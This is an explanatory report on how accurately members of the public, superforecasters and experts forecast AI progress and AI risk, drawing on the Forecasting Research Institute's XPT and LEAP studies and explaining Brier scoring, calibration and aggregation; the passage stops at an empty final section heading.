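# How accurately non-specialists forecast AI progress and AI risk, and how deliberation and question format affect their forecasts

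## Who the forecasters are and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how widely people will use them and how much harm they may do. Specialists make such forecasts, but pollsters and researchers also ask people with no technical background in AI to make them. Much of the direct evidence on whether people who do not work on AI can predict it, and whether discussion helps, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which pays panels of people to forecast and then checks their forecasts against events.

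### The public, superforecasters and experts

Non-specialists on AI include two very different groups. One is members of the general public, whom researchers survey without selecting them for knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting. The other is superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual criteria for a superforecaster, which are finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a 2010s tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most qualified through the tournament.

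Both contests consisted mainly of geopolitical questions, and neither tested knowledge of AI. Superforecasters therefore count as non-specialists on AI, but they are not ordinary members of the public either. Even if they forecast AI well, an untrained person might not, so this report keeps results for the two groups separate throughout.

Domain experts work professionally on the subject of the question, but someone who is an expert on one question may not be an expert on a related one. An economist who studies automation is an expert on jobs but may know little about how engineers train a model. In a tournament on several dangers, most experts on one danger are amateurs on the others.

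### The two main data sources

The older source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts of human extinction and lesser catastrophes, along with shorter-range questions on AI and other technologies. Bridget Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers.) Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for research on superforecasters, and his team sought experts through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Independent analysts then chose among the applicants. Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks,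 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, so a figure for "XPT experts" as a whole comes mostly from people who specialised in something other than AI. The participants argued with one another for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). FRI offered bonus payments to those who both wrote persuasive rationales and forecast accurately, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Alongside the tournament, FRI put a subset of the questions to college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, so their answers reflect the views of an educated public.

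The XPT's experts and superforecasters also differed in background. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which the risk of an AI catastrophe is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who choose to work on a danger tend to believe already that it is serious. A gap between the groups' forecasts may therefore reflect what experts know or who becomes an expert, and the tournament's design cannot separate the two.

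The newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of five or six forecasting questions that FRI launched in June 2025. It is planned to run for at least three years. FRI invited highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and it let invitees recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps the list of them. For the public sample, it invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, a platform for paid survey-takers. Some of those studies had lasted several weeks. FRI later made a special effort to recruit Republicans over 50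 and people without a college degree. Murphy and colleagues report the following figures for participation, pay and effort.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Flat pay per survey | $166.67 | $83.33 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |

FRI offers prizes for accuracy and for the best written reasons, on top of flat pay. The survey timer stops when a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up, so the recorded times probably understate the time spent. Even so, the superforecasters spent about twice as long as the experts for half the flat pay, and the public spent about five minutes on each question, including reading. Differences between groups in LEAP therefore partly reflect differences in effort.

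FRI weights the public sample to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, income, education and party. This doesn't correct for participants' willingness to stay in a forecasting study for several weeks, and if engagement helps accuracy, LEAP will overstate how accurately the public forecasts. The expert panel has a similar selection problem. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those FRI invited but 28% of those who responded, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues could check the effect of this imbalance by weighting the answers to match the make-up of the invitation list, and the aggregate results hardly changed.

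LEAP's main advantage over a single poll is that it surveys the same people repeatedly, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can track how their forecasts change. FRI first did this in the panel's eighth wave by repeating a question from the first, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will pass a certain medical exam by the end of next year. Anna says 80% and Ben says 30%. If a system passes, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If none does, Anna scores 0.64 and Ben 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores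 0.25 every time, which is a useful baseline for reading published scores.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A person who believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can expect to gain by reporting a different number. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". Forecasters are sure to have this incentive only if their pay changes in proportion to the score, and Murphy and colleagues caution that large prizes for the top few can tempt people towards extreme forecasts.

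Forecasters can also be judged on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If three of ten events happen, someone who gave each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which three to expect, and his average Brier score is 0.21. Someone who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the rest is slightly too cautious to be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful for planning and her average score is better, at 0.01.

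### Scoring quantities and dates

Many AI questions ask for an amount, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI. LEAP usually asks for three numbers: a median, which the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark a range the forecaster thinks has an even chance of containing the truth. FRI scores each number by its distance from the outcome, using a rule that is also proper. For the 25th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is 0.75 points if the forecast is too high and 0.25 if it is too low. These weights are reversed for the 75th percentile, and both are 0.5 for the median.

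Suppose Anna and Ben both give a median of 20% of working hours, but Anna's range runs from 10% to 30% and Ben's from 19% to 21%. If the true figure is 21%, Anna's three penalties add up to 5.5 and Ben's to 1. If it is 40%, Anna's add up to 25 and Ben's to 29.5. Ben's narrower range therefore gives him a smaller total penalty than Anna when the true figure is close to their median, but a larger one when it is far away. FRI uses the squared error when LEAP asks for a single number without a range.

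A date is also a quantity, but its true value is unknown until the event happens. If a milestone has not been reached by 2026, a forecast of 2024 is already wrong, but a forecast of 2040 could still turn out to be right or wrong. A common approach is to collect each person's probabilities for a range of years and, once the event has happened, check how much probability the person gave to what occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* uses this method for the XPT question about the year AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

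Raw scores are hard to average across questions that differ in units and difficulty. FRI therefore rescales scores before combining them and reports gaps in the XPT in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores were spread. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation below the average does better than about 16% of people.

### One person's score and a crowd's score

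Published comparisons often use aggregate forecasts, which combine many people's answers into a single number. An aggregate has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. Suppose five people give probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores average 0.33, while their mean forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The gain of 0.08 is the variance of the five forecasts, because under squared error the score of the mean equals the average individual score minus the variance. The mean therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. The median, which FRI mostly uses, has no such guarantee but usually behaves similarly.

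A table that compares the superforecasters' median with a typical expert gives the superforecasters an advantage, because it compares a group's combined forecast with an individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. That difference is large enough to change a conclusion, since individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, but there is weak evidence that their median forecast did beat it. A fair comparison uses individuals on both sides, or medians from groups of similar size.

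Averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If all five people in the example had read the same mistaken article and answered 10%, the mean would also be 10% and would score 0.81, no better than any individual forecast. This matters for group discussion, which can spread a mistake as easily as knowledge.

### Which forecasts anyone can score

Some forecasts can already be checked against outcomes, including those on 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. These 38 cover AI benchmarks, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so even fewer are about AI. They are also not representative of the tournament, because short-range questions resolve first, and many of these were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that continued to change slowly.

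Other forecasts cannot be scored until their resolution dates. The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and LEAP has asked about dates from the end of 2025 to 2040. Scoring also requires a way to establish what happened. FRI writes the criteria in advance, naming a data source and usually a fallback, such as a panel of outside experts. If no data exist by the resolution date, FRI plans to ask LEAP's own panellists for their best estimate of the true value. This is a weaker test because the panel's forecasts would be scored against its own estimates. Even carefully drafted questions can be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because respondents had read it in opposite ways.

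LEAP also contains intersubjective questions, whose answers depend on what a group of people will say rather than on an outside fact. One asks what percentage of LEAP panellists will, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. FRI will be able to score the forecasts, but the score will measure how well people predicted the panel's opinion.

Forecasts of human extinction are harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival, after a long wait, would give little evidence of which forecast was better. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which FRI's research director gives the XPT's headline figures for extinction from any cause by 2100: 6% from the experts and 1% from the superforecasters. If humanity survives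 the century, the 6% forecast will score 0.0036 and the 1% forecast 0.0001. That difference is less than a hundredth of the gap between Anna and Ben on the medical exam, even though one group thought the danger six times as great as the other did. Karger also says of the figures that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so both could be far off for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of AI.

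Researchers have looked for substitutes for accuracy, such as coherence, which is whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, or than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the same date. Breaking these rules shows that a forecaster has made a mistake, but following them is little evidence of accuracy. In the XPT, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. Each group's extinction estimate was lower than its catastrophe estimate, so both groups passed this test even though their extinction estimates differed by a factor of six.

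Another stand-in for accuracy is agreement with other capable people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose "reciprocal scoring", in which organisers divide highly accurate forecasters at random into teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams can have their results within days, even on a question about 2100. The reasoning is that if forecasters cannot coordinate with the other team, their own careful answer is the best guide to what a thoughtful group will say. This fails if they collude or guess lazily, so the organisers have to design rules that prevent both. Karger and colleagues call the method a silver standard and advise treating it warily, as an imperfect proxy. It tracks accuracy on short-range questions, but whether it does so over decades is unknown, and teams that share a blind spot will predict each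 other very well even if both are wrong. The same doubt applies to one of the XPT's findings. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may reflect good judgment, or people who hold the more common view may find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks.

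Nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts are right, so the most natural substitute is to trust the people whose short-range forecasts were accurate. This could settle the argument over extinction only if the more accurate forecasters leaned one way, and in the XPT they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. Near-term skill may still be useful over long horizons, but results on the 38 resolved questions can't show which side is right. FRI intends to compare the same people's accuracy on questions ending in 2024, 2030 and 2050, though even the last of these dates is fifty years before the one in the extinction question.

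## What the public expects of AI, compared with experts

Most of the AI questions asked of both the public and experts cannot be scored yet, so the answers show how far apart the groups are but not which is more accurate. On LEAP's questions about particular uses and abilities, the public usually expects less from AI than experts do. In older polls, however, Americans expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than specialists did.

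### Particular uses and abilities

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from LEAP's first three waves, using only questions where it is clear which direction means more progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 48 cases (71%) and more in 14 (21%). In the other 6 (9%), the difference was not statistically significant. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because panellists often give several percentiles for several dates, so one question on which the public predicts less progress can count up to nine times. The table shows some of the forecasts, with medians in all but the last two rows, which show averages.

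| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
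| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 is at least as great as electricity's | 63% | 43% |
| Share of LEAP panellists who will call AI progress "rapid" at the end of 2030 | 23% | 26% |

The two groups' forecasts overlap a good deal, even though these gaps look large. If we draw one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert is only somewhat more likely to predict the faster progress. Averaged over the 68 forecasts, the difference in likelihood is 16 percentage points, or about 58% to 42% if there are no ties. For work hours, it is 29 points. Members of the public also disagree widely with one another. On ride-hailing trips, a quarter of them answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 29% or more, so many of them expect more driverless cars than the median expert does.

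Superforecasters don't work on AI either, so their answers help to show whether a lack of specialist knowledge is enough to produce low forecasts. They were statistically indistinguishable from the experts in 69% of comparisons and predicted less progress in 26%. These percentages make them look much closer to the experts than the public is, partly because a difference has to be larger to be statistically significant in a group of 60 than in a group of 1,400. Random pairs give a fairer comparison, in which the experts' lead is 9.8 points over superforecasters and 16 over the public. Superforecasters therefore fall between the two groups on average, but their position varies by question. Their median for driverless ride-hailing trips in 2030 was 8%, which is below the public's, while their median for AI-discovered drugs in 2040 was 45%, three times the public's.

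The gap between public and expert forecasts tends to grow with the time horizon. On driverless cars, when experts and members of the public are paired at random, the experts' lead is 16 points for 2027 and 26 points for 2030. On drug sales, the public's median forecast is higher than the experts' for 2027, not significantly different for 2030, and well below it for 2040. Between 2027 and 2040, the experts' median rises about sixteenfold and the public's sixfold.

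In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the public and experts nearly agreed on short-term progress but differed more on longer-term progress. The forecasts used a measure from METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the wave opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the tasks would be by the end of 2026, and experts answered 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The median forecasts for when a system would reach eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

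The typical member of the public seems to expect progress to slow sharply after 2026. If the tasks lengthened from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours in December, as the public forecasts, and then kept growing by the same number of hours each month, they would reach eight hours in 2029. That is much earlier than the date the public gives, so the late date can't be explained by people extending an exponential trend in a straight line. The inference that people expect a slowdown is tentative, because those near the middle on one question may not be near the middle on the other, and asking for a date can produce different answers from asking for an amount.

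The public also expects AI to do less damage. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Low forecasts of both progress and harm are consistent if the public expects AI to matter less. They don't reflect optimism about AI, since only 42% of the public in the eighth wave expected it to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

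Part of the disagreement is about what effects AI would have, not only how fast it will improve. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, panellists forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under both slow and rapid AI progress. The experts' medians were 1.65 million deaths a year with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The public and the superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference between the two forecasts was smaller in both groups. All three groups were given the same assumptions about AI's abilities, so they disagreed here about how much those abilities would affect disease.

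### How views changed between 2025 and 2026

In its eighth wave, LEAP repeated a question about the size of AI's impact by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100% probability across the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the average level that these probabilities imply.

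| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison for experts and superforecasters includes only the 264 people who answered both times, so new people joining the panel can't explain the rise. Superforecasters began roughly midway between the public and the experts and ended much nearer the experts. Their distance from the public doubled from 0.32 of a level to 0.64, while the experts' grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

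Behind these averages, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The overall change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The superforecasters' most common choice went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

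It is unclear whether the public changed its forecast too little or the other groups changed theirs too much. Nine months of AI development is weak evidence about 2040, and forecasters who already expected rapid improvement would have had little reason to change their answers when it happened. But the public started with the lowest forecast, so rapid improvement could have surprised it most, and it is at least notable that its forecast did not change.

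### Economic growth

The public does not look especially cautious when forecasting the whole economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at FRI, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, compares economic forecasts from several groups surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers invited 1,395 members of the public through the survey platform that supplied most of LEAP's public panel, and 401 completed the survey. The final sample also included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters.

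The survey took respondents eight hours on average. Members of the public were paid $30, later raised to $40, for finishing it, while experts were paid $100 an hour. Members of the public who finish such a long survey for that amount are unlikely to be typical. Karger and colleagues did not weight the public's answers to match the US population, and they caution that the results describe only the people they recruited.

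Respondents first divided 100% probability among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can, for example, do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The public gave 40.8% to slow progress, 41.0% to moderate and 18.1% to rapid. Economists gave 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability, 12.6%.

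They then forecast annual growth in US gross domestic product, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid scenario. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
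| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the groups expect growth to stay close to the recent rate of 2.4% for the next few years. By the late 2040s, the public expects faster growth than economists do, but slower growth than people who work on AI. Whether the public is more cautious than experts therefore depends on which experts it is compared with. The public's two forecasts for the late 2040s differ by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for economists, so the public expects rapid AI progress to affect growth more than economists do. For disease deaths, by contrast, the experts expected the larger effect.

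The public's growth figures come from 261 of the 401 respondents, while the economists' come from 64 of 69. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to correct forecasts that contradicted each other, and dropped some of those left uncorrected. If that accounts for most of the missing forecasts, the public's medians mainly represent the more careful respondents.

### Early dates for human-level and sentient AI

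Older surveys give almost the opposite impression of the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive by 2028. The term meant machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

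AI researchers have given much later dates. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and her co-authors, who surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. This is a harder standard than outperforming the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, so the two dates should differ somewhat even if the groups agree about AI. The researchers' later date is more striking because they were surveyed more recently, when they had seen more progress.

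The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies moral concern for animals and AI, found similarly short timelines in its 2023 survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The median US adult expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own, within five years. About one in five respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient. These forecasts are hard to compare with experts' dates for human-level AI, because a system could do every job without feeling anything, and there is no accepted test for sentience in AI.

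The nearest recent counterparts are the "rapid" scenarios. The public's figures for these are three points higher than the experts' in LEAP and four points higher than the economists' in the economic study, which are small gaps compared with a difference of two decades. The LEAP figures are predictions of the panel's opinion, so someone certain that rapid progress would not happen could still answer 26% if she expected a quarter of the panel to disagree with her.

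### Why the public looks both slower and faster

The public appears to expect slower AI progress than experts when surveys ask about a measured quantity, but faster progress in the older surveys about broad milestones. These surveys also differ in other ways. LEAP's public panel consists largely of practised survey-takers, while Zhang and Dafoe asked different questions seven years earlier and recruited through an online polling platform. The best way to test what explains the reversal would be to ask LEAP's panel the 2018 question and ask an ordinary polling sample LEAP's questions. None of these studies did that, but they contain evidence on the likely explanations.

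Vague definitions probably explain some of the early dates. People asked about AI that is "sentient" or better than humans at most work have to decide for themselves what would count, and the respondents who thought sentient AI already existed must have used an undemanding definition. By contrast, when FRI asked for a date for METR's eight-hour tasks, a milestone with a precise definition and a known starting point, the public's median was seven years later than the experts'. So asking for the date of a milestone is not enough to make the public give earlier dates than experts.

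Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, however. The question comparing AI with electricity or agriculture is very broad, yet the public was 20 points less likely than experts to expect an impact on the scale of electricity or greater. The "rapid" scenarios describe specific capabilities in detail, such as writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days, and the public gave these scenarios slightly more weight than experts did.

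Another possibility is that people who know little about AI rely heavily on the first number they see. Murphy and colleagues showed LEAP's panellists historical figures where they existed. For work hours, the figure was 2%, and the median forecast for 2030 was five times that among the public and nine times that among experts. The 2% came from an early draft of a study, and a later draft gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If panellists had seen the middle of that range, 4.1%, the public might well have given a higher forecast. Reliance on a starting figure would also explain why the groups agree about the near future and diverge later, since questions about human-level AI have no historical figure to keep forecasts low.

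But none of these studies varied whether respondents saw a starting figure, and some results don't fit this explanation. Respondents to the economic survey saw historical growth rates, yet the public's forecasts for the late 2040s rose further above the recent rate than the economists' did. LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They knew that mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. The public's answers were nevertheless similar to the experts', whose medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

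Rounding could have raised the older figures. Someone with no idea whether a thing will happen may say "50%", and the median in the 2018 survey was 54%. Similarly, someone who can't choose between three scenarios may give each about a third, which would raise the figure for the least likely one. The public's split in the economic study was more even than the economists', though 18.1% for rapid progress is still far from a third. The Millennium Prize answers fit this explanation less well, because a habit of saying 50% would have put the public well above the experts for 2027. On the six-level impact scale, an even split would put 50% on electricity's level and above, but the public's average was 43%. Rounding may have mattered in a quick poll, but it does not account for the pattern in LEAP.

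Current news is a weaker explanation. Respondents in 2018 gave their early dates more than four years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so excitement about chatbots cannot have caused those dates. If the public's expectations followed the news closely, the LEAP panel's answers should have changed by more than 0.07 of a level between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. News could still have affected the AIMS answers in 2023, when chatbots were new to most people.

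Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless or confused answers explain why the public predicts slower AI progress than experts. They found earlier forecasts by 832 members of the public panel on 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as the temperature in May 2025 or the price of Meta's shares. They split this group in half by accuracy and compared the halves on the same 68 AI forecasts. If careless answers were lowering the public's forecasts, the more accurate half should have predicted more progress. It did so in 22% of cases and predicted less in 28%, with no significant difference in the rest. On several applications, including driverless cars and drug discovery, less accurate people tended to predict faster progress, so excluding their answers would, if anything, widen the gap with experts. The correlations between accuracy and predicted progress were weak throughout.

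This is reasonable evidence that carelessness does not explain the public's caution in LEAP, but it covers a narrow range of people. FRI had filled most of the panel with people who had been diligent in the past, and it removed another 35 members of the public who both rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing to explain their forecasts. The early dates for human-level AI come from one-off polls of people with no such record, where inattentive answers are likely to be more common.

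## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

People who forecast how AI systems will do on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, have mostly underestimated progress. Both superforecasters and people who work on AI have made this mistake. It is harder to say how the untrained public has done, because researchers have seldom scored its AI forecasts separately from its other forecasts.

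### XPT results across all subjects

The most complete test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 study of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, counting experts only on questions in their own field. The institute puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament at 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between a median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile. The gap was not statistically significant.

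Although their totals were nearly equal, the superforecasters and experts made different errors on climate technology and AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

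The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. There were too few questions to establish that superforecasters generally expect less change than experts, but the pattern is a good reason not to treat the overall tie as evidence that the two groups forecast AI equally well.

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individuals did not beat the no-change rule, though their median forecast may have. Neither individuals nor their median forecast showed any advantage over the trend rule.

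This sounds worse for the forecasters than it is, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a true chance of 5%. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case always forecasting 0% gets a perfect score and beats the correct forecast of 5%.

In 2022, however, the no-change rule would have predicted that AI systems' benchmark scores would stay the same, which was badly wrong. FRI's summary of the study does not break the comparison down by subject, so the success of the two rules is not evidence that they forecast AI better than people do.

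### The AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

The summary gives forecasts for four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

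| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants forecast benchmark scores, not yes-or-no events, so each benchmark figure is probably the chance the group gave to a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. If so, 50% would mean that the result fell in the middle of the group's expectations. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would then be fairly accurate, while the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU would mean they badly underestimated the score.

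The Olympiad forecasts are easier to score. If we treat them as answers to a yes-or-no question about whether AI would reach gold by 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Brier scores for such questions range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had not reached gold, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and the experts about 0.007.

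The experts thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their advantage looks small on this measure because squared error barely distinguishes between forecasts that are both close to zero. A single miss doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. The superforecasters' record on AI looks poor because all four results were higher than they expected.

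The four results are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single miss, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses. All four tests reward a system that reads and reasons well, so anyone who underestimated how quickly AI would improve in general would probably have forecast too little progress on every test. If the results had been unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities. The superforecasters' forecasts would then imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would make either group hard to defend.

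It is also unclear why the experts did better. They may have known more about how AI systems were improving, or they may just have expected more from AI. The XPT's experts were volunteers, many of whom had chosen to work on catastrophic risks, and people who already expect AI to transform the world will tend to give high forecasts for benchmarks whether or not they understand the technology. High forecasts were more accurate on these four questions, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Questions on which AI progress fell short of expectations would help to do so.

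### What the public's score in the XPT can show

The public sample did much worse than either group. Its members scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This gap is ten times the gap between the tournament's best and worst groups.

However, this result is about forecasting in general. The public answered only some of the tournament's questions, and FRI's summary neither lists the AI questions among them nor gives the public a separate score on AI. The public could have been less accurate than the experts mainly on other topics, such as nuclear weapons or carbon capture. It might even have done better than the experts on some AI questions, since an uninformed forecast of 50% can beat a confident, well-researched one when an unlikely event happens, as the Olympiad example shows.

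The two groups also worked under very different conditions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They worked first alone and then in online groups, and they competed for prizes. Members of the public filled in a survey, with no teammates to point out a misread question or a missed statistic.

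The experts' results suggest that these circumstances mattered. The experts were not selected for forecasting skill, yet they were as accurate as the superforecasters, who had been among the best in earlier tournaments. Their specialist knowledge may have made up for their lack of a record, but they also had the same kind of experience in the tournament as the superforecasters, including the hours, the prizes and the arguments. FRI's summary does not compare accuracy before and after the debates, so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed.

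Combining the public's answers would probably not have closed the gap. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation among the tournament's participants. If it did the same for the public, their median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical individual participant. The actual gap could be larger or smaller, depending on how often members of the public made the same errors.

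The XPT is good evidence that college graduates who answer a survey quickly forecast less accurately than people who work hard on their forecasts for months. It doesn't show whether the same graduates would have forecast as accurately with the same time and incentives, or how accurate their forecasts about AI were.

### Other forecasts of benchmarks, computing power and money

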